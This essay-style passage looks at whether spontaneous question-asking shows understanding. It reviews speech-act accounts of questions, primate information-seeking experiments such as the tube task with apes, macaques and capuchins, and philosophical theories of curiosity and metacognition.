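# Spontaneous Question-Asking as Evidence of Understanding in Animals and Machines

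## What counts as a spontaneous question

A question, in the everyday sense, is an attempt to get someone to tell the asker something. Preschool children ask questions constantly, mostly without prompting. Apes that learned signs or tokens from human teachers answered questions and asked for food and tickling, but many writers hold that none of them ever asked a question of its own. The philosopher John Holbo (2016), in *Distributed Disconfirmation*, quotes the psychologists Ann and David Premack on Sarah, a chimpanzee who learned to communicate with plastic tokens. The Premacks wrote that Sarah understood her trainers' questions but never delayed a trainer after a lesson by asking where the trainer was going or when she would be back.

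Joseph Jordania, the ethnomusicologist whose book prompted Holbo's essay, thought this contrast marked a boundary between species. In his view, asking a question means recognising that another individual has a mind one can draw on for information, and apes lack that recognition. Conversely, an unprompted question from a parrot or an AI system might be evidence that it had noticed a gap in what it knew, wanted the gap filled and had some idea who could fill it. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on what counts as a question and how strictly one defines "unprompted".

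### Asking for things, searching, and asking to be told

Grammar is a poor guide to whether someone has asked a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Questions* distinguishes an interrogative sentence from its content, and both from the act a speaker performs by uttering it. People can ask a question without using an interrogative sentence. The philosopher Jane Friedman's draft paper *the interrogative structure of inquiry* (2026) gives the example "You ate the whole thing?", which has the word order of a statement. Friedman cites the linguist Tanya Stivers, who found that people phrase most of their yes-or-no questions this way in American English conversation, and Matthew Dryer's data on 842 languages, 138 of which have no interrogative grammar for such questions. Pointing at a book with an enquiring look can be enough. People can also utter an interrogative sentence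 without asking a question, or to do something else as well. The psychologist Herbert Clark analyses "Do you know the time?" as literally a question about what the hearer knows and indirectly a request to be told the time. So an ape could ask a question without grammar, and a question mark in a machine's output doesn't necessarily mean that the machine has asked one.

The Premacks described a scene in which a chimpanzee gets her food every day at the same time and place, and one day the food is not there. Suppose that her keeper is standing nearby, and that she has symbols for "give", "where" and "food". She might produce "give food", which is a request for a thing. The keeper can satisfy it by fetching a banana without telling her anything. She might instead ignore the keeper and search the room, lifting lids. She could do this with nobody else there, and it is information-seeking, a broad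 term for any behaviour that serves to gain information. Or she might turn to the keeper and produce "where food" in order to be told. Only this third act is a request for information, meaning a communicative act intended to get another to tell the asker something. A true reply satisfies it even if the food is behind a locked door and she stays hungry.

It is hard to tell asking for food from asking about food. Holbo calls these "asking to do" and "asking to tell", and notes that an observer can write down the same miaow from a cat as "Where is dinner?", "Give me dinner!" or "I'm hungry!". The animal's next action is more informative than the symbols it uses. If a chimpanzee produces "where food" and heads for the shed when her keeper points to it, she was probably asking where the food was. If she instead repeats the phrase until someone feeds her, she was probably using it to demand a meal.

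Friedman would object to so firm a line between searching and asking someone. Anyone who wants to know whether a book is in the library can search the shelves or ask the librarian, and Friedman argues that both are ways of putting a question to a source of information. The same curiosity starts and guides both, and both succeed when the source provides the answer. Even in conversation, Friedman holds, dealing with the other person is only a means of finding out. This seems right as an account of motive, and it is a good reason to take an interest in animals that only search. But asking the librarian also involves picking out another individual who may know and getting that individual to speak, which searching the shelves does not. Holbo adds that any animal with sense organs gathers information more or less all the time, so a theory that counts every such act as questioning would have to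 count perception in general. Gaze-following is a marginal case, because a baboon that looks where another baboon is looking has learned something from it without asking it for anything.

### Sincere, staged and polite questions

Accounts of asking usually start with the philosopher John Searle, who in 1969 classed questions as a kind of request in which the speaker tries to get the hearer to answer. Ordinarily, the asker also lacks the answer and wants it. Nielsen (2020), in *Expanding Searle's analysis of interrogative speech acts*, treats lacking the answer as a preparatory condition, a circumstance the act takes for granted. Wanting the answer is the sincerity condition, the state of mind the act expresses. The linguist Arnold Zwicky (2018), in *Asking questions and giving commands*, adds that the asker thinks the addressee might be able to supply the missing information.

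One can see why the ignorance condition is plausible by trying to violate it. *One Kind of Asking* (Whitcomb, 2017) gives the example of someone sincerely wondering aloud, "Am I the only omniscient being?" The question presupposes that the speaker is omniscient, yet asking it implies that there is something the speaker does not know. *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions* (Gaszczyk, 2023) gives a more ordinary example. "I know it is snowing, but is it snowing?" makes no sense, while "I believe that it's snowing, but is it snowing?" is fine, because believing leaves room for doubt. If a friend who has done the shopping asks whether there is milk in the fridge, it is fair to reply that the friend already knows.

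Many perfectly good interrogative sentences fail these conditions. A teacher who asks a pupil when Caesar crossed the Rubicon already knows the answer, or at least has it at hand, and wants to find out whether the pupil knows it. A rhetorical question fails more completely, since the speaker neither needs an answer nor is trying to get one. A polite question can fail for a different reason: someone who asks "How is your mother?" out of duty may well not know how she is, but does not care to find out.

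The asker's reaction to a reply can show that the question was an exam question. Habgood-Coote (2025) observes in *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry* that people who learn something new from a reply tend to say "oh!", whereas a teacher who hears the right answer says "good!".

Ordinary speakers apply the word "question" more loosely than Searle's conditions suggest. The philosopher Lani Watson showed people short scenes from a day in the life of a teacher called Sarah, with roughly 5,000 people responding to each, and asked whether the scene contained a question. *On asking* (Flamini, 2026) reexamines the results. The middle columns below apply Searle's conditions to some of the scenes, broadly following Flamini's reading.

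| What Sarah does | Wants an answer she lacks | Tries to get another person to answer | Respondents who saw a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks colleagues how many countries there are | Yes | Yes | 95% |
| Asks a pupil how many pencils are left on the table | No | Yes | 84% |
| Looks up an unfamiliar word in a dictionary | Yes | No | 81% |
| Looks both ways before crossing a road | Yes | No | 66% |
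| Asks a colleague about minutes she knows he has not read | No | Yes | 62% |
| Wonders silently how big the universe is | Yes | No | 53% |
| Mutters "how are you" to a colleague she dislikes | No | No | 38% |
| Exclaims "will it ever stop raining" | No | No | 35% |

Watson concluded that a question is simply an act of seeking information. Flamini thinks people use the word for two different things, a speech act that aims at an answer and a state of mind in which a question is unresolved. The figures fit that proposal quite well, since agreement is nearly complete only where both are present. It is less clear why more than a third of respondents still saw a question in the last two scenes, though the interrogative wording may have been enough for them.

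Habgood-Coote objects more generally that Searle's account leaves out too much real asking. In 1852 the abolitionist Frederick Douglass asked an audience what the Fourth of July was to the American slave, and then told them. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert presented his colleagues with a set of problems that none of them could yet solve. Both were asking, and Habgood-Coote suggests that asking in general is a proposal to inquire together. That may be right, but Searle's conditions can still serve the narrower purpose of identifying questions that reveal ignorance and a wish to end it. Hilbert's questions reveal both, even though nobody in the hall had the solutions, so it is safer to require only that the asker address a possible source of the answer. Douglass's question and the teacher's reveal neither.

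### What "spontaneous" rules out

A spontaneous question is a request for information that no one has prompted, scripted or directly rewarded on that occasion. Each condition rules out another explanation for the question. A child told to "ask Grandma about her trip" may ask without being interested in the trip. A booking program displays "What date would you like to travel?" to every customer at the same point because a programmer put it there.

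Imitated questions are also scripted, though more loosely, because the words come from someone else's earlier behaviour. According to Jordania, Sarah, for example, sometimes took the tokens from her trainers, repeated the questions they had asked her and then repeated her own answers. The questions were well formed, but she was reproducing a lesson in which she had already given the answers.

Reward needs more care, because answers are valuable in themselves. A chimpanzee who asks where the food is may eat as a result, and that doesn't count against her having asked a question. But if a trainer gives her a grape each time she presses the symbol for "what", she could be pressing it just to get grapes, with no question in mind. An experimenter can test whether grapes or answers sustain the behaviour by first giving grapes with useless answers, then useful answers without grapes, and seeing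 under which condition she keeps pressing.

No sharp line separates spontaneous questions from prompted ones, because prompts vary in strength. An adult can order a child to ask a question, invite questions in general, or put a locked box on the table and say nothing. The adult can also do nothing at all, as when a child watches the bathwater drain and asks where it goes. The Premacks' missing meal is like the locked box, since the experimenter sets up the situation but leaves it to the animal to ask about it.

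The definition refers to a particular occasion because excluding every questioner with past exposure to questions would exclude everyone. Every child who asks a question has heard adults ask and answer them, and a language model, an AI system trained to predict text, has learned from a vast number of questions that people wrote. It is more useful to consider how much of a particular question comes from that exposure. For example, a child's hundredth "what's that?" owes more to habit than a question nobody in the house has asked before.

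### Five steps, and what they might be evidence of

Zwicky's description of ordinary asking covers ignorance, desire, a belief about the addressee and the request itself. A full account should also include choosing one question among many and using the reply. If the belief about the addressee and the request count as one step, there are five steps, which the chimpanzee with the missing meal would go through as follows.

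1. *Noticing a gap.* She registers that the food is missing, and also that its whereabouts are unsettled for her.
2. *Wanting it filled.* She is after the location, and not only the meal.
3. *Choosing what to ask.* She produces "where" and not "who" or "when". The choice already reflects some knowledge, because a question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a true answer. "Where is the food?" presupposes that there is food somewhere.
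4. *Addressing a possible source.* She turns to the keeper, who was there all morning, and not to a visitor who has just walked in.
5. *Using the answer.* She goes to the shed if the keeper indicates the shed, and to the cupboard if the keeper indicates the cupboard.

Some of these steps can occur without the others. An animal that searches alone may complete every step except addressing a source, while an examiner chooses questions carefully and addresses the right person but already knows the answers. Noticing a gap can be understood in two ways. It might involve metacognition, which means representing or monitoring one's own knowledge, ignorance or uncertainty, as when someone thinks "I don't know where the food is". Or it might require only a questioning attitude, a desire-like state whose content is a question, such as where the food is, and includes no thought about oneself.

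Nobody can observe these steps directly, so a question can serve at most as a marker, meaning an observable behaviour that people take as evidence, though not proof, of a mental capacity. Behaviour alone may not show what someone is doing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry, a man who bows deeply may be paying his respects, suffering from indigestion or looking for a contact lens. A marker is stronger evidence the less often the behaviour occurs without the capacity.

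Besides metacognition, arguments about question-asking often involve world models and agency. A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system can use to predict and plan. The chimpanzee has one, at least of her own surroundings, if she can work out that food that was in the box this morning but is not there now must have gone somewhere. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions based on their expected results. A weather simulation has a kind of world model but pursues no goals, so evidence for one capacity is not automatically evidence for the other.

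Consciousness is a separate issue. A creature is conscious if it has experiences, for example if not knowing something feels like anything to it, and no definition given so far mentions experience. Holbo makes much the same point about communication when he denies that feeling a need for information is part of what makes a signal a question. The absence of questions is also weak evidence that a creature isn't conscious, since a newborn baby presumably feels hunger but cannot ask questions.

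## How animals act on missing information

A chimpanzee can look for missing food without involving anyone else. Looking is easier to study than asking because an experimenter can control what the animal has already seen and count how often it checks before acting. Many apes and monkeys check mainly when they lack information, but researchers still disagree about whether they know that they lack it.

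### The tube task

One of the earliest observations concerns the token-using chimpanzee Sarah. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports that researchers often credit it to the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff. In the paper's account, Sarah had to choose between two opaque containers, one with a reward she could have at once and the other with a better reward she would have to wait for. She could peek into one first, and she tended to do so when she was unsure which held the better reward.

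Sarah may not have known she was unsure. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that they did not yet know whether she could tell guessing from knowing. They planned to show her clear examples of both, such as a man predicting the colour of the next marble he would draw from an opaque urn and then from a transparent one. If she learned a symbol for each, they could test whether she applied the symbols correctly to her own choices.

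In 2001 the psychologists Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter published a test that needs no symbols, and most later work builds on it. An experimenter sets two or more opaque tubes on a platform just out of an animal's reach, with the open ends facing the animal. The experimenter shows the animal a piece of food and puts it in one tube, either in full view or behind a screen. Behind the screen, the experimenter reaches into every tube so that sounds and movements don't reveal where the food is. The platform then slides forward and the animal touches one tube. It gets the food if it picks the right tube, and it has no second try if it doesn't. Nobody tells the animal to look, but it can bend down and see inside the tubes before choosing.

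Call and Carpenter first tested three chimpanzees and three orangutans with two tubes. The apes bent down to look more often when a screen had blocked their view. On those trials they chose correctly 83% of the time if they looked and 45% of the time, about chance, if they did not. Making them wait five seconds before choosing also increased looking, presumably because it gave them time to check.

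The results were more uneven with three tubes and eleven chimpanzees. Three chimpanzees never looked, four looked on the first trial with a screen, and the others started later, some quite suddenly. On the screened trials, the chimpanzees found the food 82% of the time when they looked and 46% of the time when they didn't. Call and Carpenter also gave the task to twelve children aged about two and a half, using stickers and small toys instead of food. Ten children looked, and they almost always found the prize when they did.

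The apes often looked when they had no need to. In the three-tube version, they kept looking in half of the trials in which their first look had already revealed the food. Call later compared this to a traveller who checks again for a passport before leaving for the airport, since checking takes little effort and could prevent a serious mistake. A look by itself is therefore poor evidence of ignorance, and the useful evidence is the difference in looking between trials with and without the screen.

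### Could a simple rule explain the looking?

An animal could show that difference without knowing anything about its own knowledge, by following the rule "search until you see food, then take it". If it watched the food go into a tube, it has already seen the food and can reach for it. If a screen blocked its view, it still has to search. An animal following this rule should stop searching when it sees any food, and should keep searching for food it hasn't seen, even when it could work out where the food must be. The rule also gives it no reason to look for anything inedible.

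Sound and inference are both problems for the rule. When Call shook the tube with the food in it, apes that could use the rattle to locate food looked less often, although they had not seen any. In the two-tube version, apes that looked into an empty tube first chose the other one without checking it on 27% of trials. They did this less often with three tubes, and only two of the eight chimpanzees that found two empty tubes ever chose the third unchecked.

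*Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools* (Perdue, Evans and Beran, 2018) describes an experiment that made inference easier to detect by making search take more effort. Three chimpanzees, Lana, Sherman and Mercury, faced five containers with lids that they could lift only with a length of plastic pipe. After hiding a marshmallow, an experimenter lifted one lid to show either the marshmallow or an empty container. The chimpanzee could then point to a container straight away or take the pipe. If it took the pipe, it had to lift lids and hand the pipe back before it could point. With practice, all three chimpanzees came to take the pipe mainly when they had seen an empty container.

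In the crucial trials, the experimenter lifted four lids at once and all four containers were empty, so the marshmallow had to be in the fifth. Sherman seldom took the pipe on these trials. Lana and Mercury took it as often as when they had seen only one empty container. Mercury may have partly inferred where the marshmallow was, because he opened the fifth container first on 9 of 14 trials, as if to confirm a guess. Lana did so on 6 of 12.

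Perdue and colleagues then tested whether the chimpanzees would stop searching once they saw food. They showed the chimpanzees either a grape alone or a grape and a marshmallow, hid the food, and then revealed only the grape. All three chimpanzees preferred marshmallows. They took the pipe more often when there was still a marshmallow to find, although the difference was statistically significant only for Sherman and Lana. Even Lana used the pipe on only about half of the trials where she needed it.

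One could revise the rule to "search until you see the best food on offer". That would fit most of what Lana and Mercury did, though even this requires an animal to remember what is hidden. It does not fit Sherman, who pointed to a container in which he had never seen food. Other apes have shown mixed results on inference, and gorillas given four tubes did not use inference to shorten their search. Subias and colleagues suggest that reasoning about where the food must be while keeping track of what one knows may be too much to do at once. So the best evidence that apes stop searching once they have worked out the answer comes from a few individuals and a minority of trials.

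Apes also seek information other than the location of food. In an earlier experiment, chimpanzees trained to use symbols had to name the food in a box to get it. They knew where it was, but if they had not seen what it was, they checked the box before naming the food.

Bohn, Allritz and colleagues (2017), in *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes*, hid tools instead of food. Seven chimpanzees and seven orangutans could see a banana pellet on one table, about 17 centimetres out of reach. Three sticks lay on another table, one 20 centimetres long and two 10 centimetres long. On some trials the apes saw the sticks before a small barrier covered them, and on others the barrier was there from the start. An ape could see over the barrier by rising a little.

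The apes looked over the barrier more often when they had not already seen the sticks. They did so even in the first block of trials, before they had searched for food in the same set-up, so they weren't just carrying over a food-searching habit. If they had not seen the sticks and did not look, they chose no better than chance. They also looked less when the ends of the sticks stuck out from under the barrier, although the visible ends gave no clue to length. Bohn and colleagues think a visible stick may have tempted the apes to choose too soon, or the apes may have felt less uncertain when they could see that sticks were there.

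A sceptic can still call this foraging, since the apes wanted the stick only to get the pellet. Bohn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether apes would seek information about threats or mates in the same way. But this foraging explanation is much broader than the original rule, which was that an ape searches only until it sees food. The pellet was in plain sight throughout the stick trials, so an ape following that rule would have had no reason to look over the barrier.

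### Effort, peanuts and competing habits

Sceptics have also proposed two explanations that do not require a search rule. The first is that animals learn during the experiment that looking is rewarded when some cue, such as the screen, is present. The second is that an old habit of looking around competes with a strong attraction to any tube the animal has watched food go into. If the animal has not seen where the food went, no tube attracts it strongly, so it looks around.

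Changing the effort and the reward can help test these explanations. If a learned cue controls looking, extra effort should either make no difference or reduce looking equally whether or not the animal knows where the food is. But when looking takes more effort, apes cut out much of the unnecessary looking and keep most of the necessary looking. If looking is a weak habit that competes with grabbing, better food should strengthen the urge to grab and so reduce needless looks. Call found that apes made more needless looks when the food was better. That counts against competing tendencies, although Subias and colleagues point out that apes may just enjoy looking at nice food.

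Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, tried both changes with ten free-ranging monkeys at a feeding site on the Japanese island of Awaji, using four tubes. Instead of using a screen, the experimenter either put a finger only into the tube with the food, or passed the food from hand to hand and put fingers into all four tubes. Lowering the apparatus made it harder to look inside. The ordinary reward was a piece of sweet potato or carrot, and the better one was a peanut. The table gives the average percentage of trials on which the monkeys looked before choosing.

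| Conditions | Monkey saw which tube held the food | Monkey could not tell which tube held the food |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to look, ordinary food | 56% | 92% |
| Hard to look, ordinary food | 29% | 73% |
| Easy to look, peanut | 54% | 92% |
| Hard to look, peanut | 37% | 69% |

Over all conditions, the monkeys looked on 82% of the trials where they could not tell which tube held the food and 44% of the trials where they could. When they could not tell, they found the food on 82% of trials if they looked and about 25% if they did not, which is chance with four tubes. When they looked despite having seen where the food went, they looked first into the right tube 95% of the time, so they had not forgotten.

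Peanuts had no reliable effect on looking, which gives little support to the idea of competing tendencies. The results for effort are harder to interpret. Looking fell in both columns when it became harder, but the experimenter had chosen the heights for each monkey according to how often it looked, so some overall fall was built into the design. More tellingly, five of the ten monkeys cut back on looking only when they already knew where the food was, and the difference was significant for three of them. The case against a learned cue therefore rests on about half of the monkeys. An earlier experiment with free-ranging rhesus macaques adds some support, since they also tended to search when they were ignorant. Each of those monkeys had only one trial, so it could not have learned a cue during the test.

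### Looking in the wrong place

An animal that knows what it is missing should look where the missing information is. Most versions of the tube task cannot test this because they offer only one way to look. In *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025) gave nine capuchins at Edinburgh Zoo two ways to look. The monkeys chose among three cups on a transparent shelf, each with one compartment on top and another underneath. They could stand up to look into the top compartments or crouch to look up through the shelf at the bottom ones.

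One cup had food in both compartments and was the best choice. Sometimes the experimenter filled the tops in view and the undersides behind a screen, so the monkey needed to crouch to find it. At other times the experimenter hid the filling of the tops instead, and the monkey needed to stand.

The capuchins peeked more when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent, so their looking was selective. But they did not match the direction of their look to the information they lacked. They chose the best cup on 58% of trials after an appropriate look and 48% otherwise, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Some monkeys had started peeking before the experimenter finished filling the cups, so Jordan and colleagues moved the table back to prevent this. The monkeys still did not match their looks to the information they lacked.

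The monkeys may have had too little reason to try, since every cup in that experiment held food. The next experiment, with sixteen monkeys and four cups, therefore rewarded only one choice. The other cups were either empty or sealed with a lid. The monkeys could look from below to see which cups held food, or from above to see which had lids. In some trials all four cups held food, so the monkeys only needed to find out which was open. In others all four were open, and they only needed to find out which held food. The monkeys again peeked more when they could not see the cups properly, but whether they looked from above or below did not depend on what they needed to find out.

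These capuchins seem to have noticed that information was missing without knowing what it was, and choosing a question requires both. It would be unfair to conclude that apes are better at this, because most of the ape experiments gave them no chance to look in the wrong place.

Capuchins in earlier studies did worse in some respects. Subias and colleagues describe monkeys that looked into transparent tubes when they didn't need to, and into opaque bent tubes where looking couldn't reveal the food. When experimenters made looking harder, capuchins looked less often, whether or not they needed to look. Lemurs of three species showed no sign of searching selectively. In a similar task, dogs did not distinguish between food they had watched someone hide and food they had not.

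A failure may have more to do with the task than with the animal. The lemur experiment used transparent tubes in trials where looking was unnecessary, and lemurs may not understand transparency. Looking was also so easy that they had little reason to do it only when they needed to. Lemurs rely heavily on scent, so a version that hid smells instead of sights might suit them better.

### Searching without knowing that one does not know

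Taken together, the experiments make it unlikely that a single search rule or learned cue explains all of the apes' and macaques' behavior. Many psychologists draw a stronger conclusion. Tomasello (2022) argues in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* that apes monitor their own uncertainty and sometimes decide to gather more information as a result. If he is right, apes should look when they lack information, stop looking once they have the answer, however they got it, and weigh the effort of looking against the risk of a mistake, and to some extent they do all three.

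In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) accept that the animals are flexible but think it is wrong to conclude that they have metacognition. They argue that one mental process can control another without representing it. Attention, for example, controls perception but is not considered metacognition.

In their view, a searching animal has only a questioning attitude. For example, a monkey may know that food is in one of two boxes but not which one. Failing to remember the location triggers the attitude, which drives the monkey to look until it forms a belief that answers the question. The attitude is about the food, even though the monkey's ignorance causes it. Similarly, low blood sugar can make an animal hungry without the animal having any thoughts about blood sugar.

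This account predicts nearly everything the metacognitive one does. A monkey with a questioning attitude will look when the location is missing and stop when it has an answer, whether the answer comes from seeing, hearing or inference. Curiosity can also compete with other motives, so effort and reward should affect whether the monkey looks. The account also fits Sherman's behavior, because once he had worked out where the marshmallow was, his question had an answer and he had no reason to take the pipe. The experiments that are evidence against "search until you see food" are therefore not evidence against Carruthers and Williams's account.

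Even if the two accounts predict the same behaviour, there are reasons to prefer Carruthers and Williams's. One is that questioning attitudes seem to be common among creatures that few people credit with metacognition. Pigeons, for instance, will give up some of their food to learn a few seconds early whether any is coming. Another is that human metacognition is not very good. People judge their own knowledge with limited accuracy, children develop the ability late, and it varies across cultures. Carruthers and Williams argue that if monkeys already had metacognition, evolution would have had plenty of time to improve it in humans, who learn so much from others. This argument is suggestive at best, since they accept that an ability can persist without improving.

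Capuchins do poorly at tasks that macaques and apes pass, which is a problem for Carruthers and Williams's view that all mammals and birds have questioning attitudes. They attribute the difference to temperament, because capuchins tend to try everything quickly while macaques are more cautious. That may be true, but temperament could be used to excuse almost any failure unless someone measures it separately.

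Carruthers and Williams have better evidence for a related argument about risk. Much of the case for animal metacognition comes from experiments in which the animal doesn't search for anything. A macaque might have to judge which of two lines is longer, with food for a correct answer and a boring pause for a wrong one. It can also press a symbol to skip the trial, and it skips hard trials most often. The macaque may know it is uncertain, but Carruthers and Williams suggest instead that it expects either answer to lead to a pause and prefers to move on.

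If so, skipping should depend on how risky a guess is. Capuchins rarely skipped trials when they had two options, which gave a guess a 50% chance of success. When experimenters gave them six options, which cut that chance below 20%, the monkeys began to skip hard trials.

Carruthers and Williams also draw on an experiment they ran with several colleagues on human adults. Participants did a skipping task modelled on the monkeys' and a second task in which they reported their confidence. If both tasks used metacognition, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was close to zero. Autistic participants did as well as the others on the skipping task but less well at reporting confidence. A defender of animal metacognition could say that skipping and reporting use two separate kinds of metacognition. Carruthers and Williams admit this is possible,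 but reply that the monkeys' ability would then no longer look like an early form of human self-awareness.

Subias and colleagues defend the idea of a simpler kind of metacognition, which some researchers call procedural. An animal might feel uncertain and use that feeling to guide its behaviour without having any concept of knowledge. Their strongest evidence comes from experiments in which rhesus macaques' confidence varied independently of their performance. In one experiment, the contrast of the pictures that the monkeys had to match affected their confidence but not their accuracy. In others, researchers temporarily disabled parts of the frontal cortex, and the monkeys remembered as well as before but became worse at judging whether they had remembered correctly.

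This result is a real difficulty for part of the case against metacognition. Carruthers and Williams argue that having a memory just means behaving one way with it and another way without it. If nothing else were involved, it would be hard to damage the monkeys' confidence without damaging their memory, so some other process must be assessing their chances of being right. But that process could be an estimate of risk, which could also fail while memory stayed intact and need not represent the monkey's own mind. In addition, the monkeys in these experiments were judging answers, not searching for them, so applying the result to the tube task takes a further step.

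Carruthers and Williams propose a more direct test in people. Some participants would do a task in which they sometimes need to look for information, while also rating their confidence in something else. Others would do the same task alongside an equally difficult one that involves no self-assessment. If searching depends on metacognition, rating confidence should disrupt it more than the other task does, but Carruthers and Williams predict no difference.

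For now, the tube task supports only the weaker version of noticing a gap. It shows that missing information puts some animals in a state that ends when they get the answer. They may also think "I don't know where the food is", but none of the searches described so far requires that thought.

### Other individuals as sources

The searches also require very little from anyone else, though Subias and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues included a second individual. Chimpanzees and children chose between two boxes, hoping for the larger reward. The boxes then turned to show a second view through lenses that could make the rewards look larger or smaller. When the second view conflicted with their first choice, the chimpanzees and five-year-olds peeked in from the top before deciding, but the three-year-olds did not.

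In the next part, a partner of the same species saw the contents and pointed to one of the boxes. Children of both ages tended to check again if the partner disagreed with their first choice. The chimpanzees ignored the disagreement, even though a conflict between two of their own views had led them to look.

Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans and several species of macaque all search selectively, and capuchins do so less strictly. In some of the experiments the animals had to point to the container they wanted, but they were requesting an object, not information. To find out what was inside, they looked for themselves or used a piece of pipe. Experimenters also avoided giving hints, which made them useless as informants. In the marshmallow experiments, the experimenter who had hidden the food kept her head down and her eyes closed while the chimpanzees searched. The chimpanzees had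 little reason to ask her anything, so their failure to ask is not evidence that apes are unable to.

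## What drives a creature to seek an answer

An ape that bends to look into a tube has some motive for looking, and so does a child who asks where the bathwater goes. Philosophers and psychologists usually call this motive curiosity, but they disagree about how widely the word applies. Some reserve it for an interest in information for its own sake. Friedman (2026), in *The Examined Life*, uses it for the state anyone is in when a question arises for them, even if they want the answer only for some further purpose. In this broad sense, a hungry chimpanzee can be curious about where her food is.

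Philosophers have three main accounts of what drives a creature to seek an answer, and they differ in how much the creature must have in mind. On the first, it must want knowledge, which seems to require some idea of knowing. On the second, it needs only a question, such as where the food is. On the third, it needs neither, only an urge to do things that tend to bring information.

### Wanting to know

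The traditional account treats curiosity as a desire to know, which fits the way people talk. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, gives a careful version in which someone curious about who won a game has an intrinsic desire to come to know who won, though other desires may outweigh it. Each qualification deals with a counterexample. The desire has to be intrinsic because a patient who needs to know whether the pharmacy is open, but only wants the medicine, isn't curious in Haziza's sense. It has to be a desire to *come* to know because people also want to keep knowledge they already have. Other desires may outweigh it because someone who hears that learning what is in a box would kill them may be very curious about the box and still leave it shut.

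Haziza's evidence is mostly about which statements make sense. It sounds contradictory to say that someone is curious why dogs bark but has no desire to know why. Belief doesn't seem to be enough to end curiosity, since someone who believes their lottery ticket lost can still be curious whether it did.

If the desire-to-know account is right, and wanting to know requires a concept of knowledge, then a creature that asks out of curiosity is thinking about its own mind. But many animals behave as if they were curious. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) describes rats that had gone 24 hours without food and still explored fresh bedding before they ate. Octopuses handled plastic toys equally often whether they were hungry or full, so they were probably not mistaking the toys for food. Bees make exploratory flights around the hive before they start foraging. Defenders of the account seem forced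 either to deny that these animals are curious or to credit them with an idea of their own knowledge.

### Having a question in mind

Dennis Whitcomb, Jane Friedman and Peter Carruthers each tried to avoid that choice by treating curiosity as a questioning attitude. On this account, the rat in its new bedding needs something like the concepts "what" and "where" to be curious, but it doesn't need a concept of knowledge.

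Whitcomb treats curiosity as a desire whose content is a question and which only knowledge satisfies. Haziza objects that this makes some different desires identical. Ann might want to know what Bob is doing or to see what he is doing, and a phone call could satisfy only the first desire. Yet both desires would have the same content, "what is Bob doing?" Friedman and Carruthers avoid the problem by treating curiosity as its own kind of attitude rather than an ordinary desire.

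On this account, someone who asks a question aloud is expressing a question they already have. *Questions in Development* (2020) applies the idea to infants and toddlers. Their early questions would then express questioning attitudes and would not be evidence of early metacognition. Similarly, an unprompted question from an ape or a parrot would be evidence that the animal has a questioning attitude, but not that it has metacognition.

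Critics have argued that curiosity still requires metacognition, because emotions begin with an appraisal. An animal becomes afraid when it takes something to be dangerous. It would then seem to become curious when it takes itself to be ignorant, which would be a thought about its own mind. Carruthers replies, as he does about the searching monkeys, that ignorance can cause curiosity without the animal representing that ignorance. His later paper *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* explains how this might work, using a kind of model that neuroscientists developed for recognition and judgement.

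### Two males and a threat

In an accumulator model, each possible answer has its own population of neurons. Each population's activity builds up, with some random fluctuation, as evidence for its answer comes in, and the populations inhibit one another. The brain chooses the answer whose population first reaches a set threshold of activity. A lower threshold makes decisions faster but leads to more mistakes.

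Carruthers imagines a female chimpanzee who hears the alpha male, the highest-ranking male in her group, give a threat-grunt to an adolescent. One population of neurons represents the alpha winning and another represents the adolescent winning. She has seen enough fights to expect the alpha to win, so the first population quickly reaches the threshold and she pays no more attention. Later she hears the second-ranking male threaten the alpha. Now both outcomes are plausible, so the two populations inhibit each other and neither reaches the threshold. Because the result matters for her future dealings with the males, the deadlock produces an attitude with the content "who will win", and she looks up to watch.

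To see why the deadlock occurs, suppose that the threshold is 0.8 and that each population settles at the strength of its evidence minus half of its rival's activity (the numbers here are invented). In the first encounter, the evidence is 1 for the alpha and 0.2 for the adolescent. The alpha's population pushes its rival down to zero and settles at 1, above the threshold. In the second encounter, the evidence is 1 for each male, and each population settles at about 0.67, since 1 minus half of 0.67 is about 0.67. There is more total evidence than before, but the chimpanzee has no prediction because neither population reaches 0.8. Everything her neurons represent in this process is about the males.

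In this version, the brain would have to wait for some time limit before treating the contest as a failure, because a population that hasn't reached its threshold may still do so. But curiosity often starts almost at once. In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), Carruthers therefore added a separate population that signals ignorance and races against the others. He drew support from research on how people decide whether a string of letters is a word. Their performance is fitted well by a model with a separate accumulator for "not a word", which gains strength as recognition fails.

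The new signal carries information about the animal's own ignorance, so Carruthers accepts that it is metacognitive in a sense. He calls it "model-free" because it doesn't draw on even a simple model of the animal's mind. The signal triggers curiosity and need not contribute to self-awareness.

Haziza thinks that critics who make concessions of this kind have granted the main point. If an animal can detect when it lacks knowledge, and then acts in ways that reliably produce knowledge, Haziza sees no reason to deny that it wants to know, whatever concepts it has. Haziza also complains that critics apply a double standard, because they accept everyday talk as evidence that animals are curious but not as evidence that animals have desires about their own perception. People say that a cat wants to look out of the window as readily as they say that it is curious.

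The complaint about everyday talk is fair, but Haziza's test for desire seems too broad. By that test, a hungry dog would want a certain level of blood sugar, because its body detects a low level and eating raises it.

Nagel offers a better argument that knowledge has some role in curiosity. If curiosity only drove animals to end their indecision, a false belief would satisfy it as well as a true one, and it is hard to see why evolution would favour animals that were confidently wrong. So curiosity probably exists because it produces knowledge. Nagel compares it to thirst, which responds to the concentration of ions in the brain but has the function of keeping the whole body's fluids in balance. This is a good reason to describe curiosity as aimed at knowledge, but a curious animal need not think about knowledge, just as a thirsty one need not think about fluid balance. If "desire to know"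 means only a state with this function, a question that expresses such a desire is no evidence that the asker can reflect on its own mind.

### An urge with no question in it

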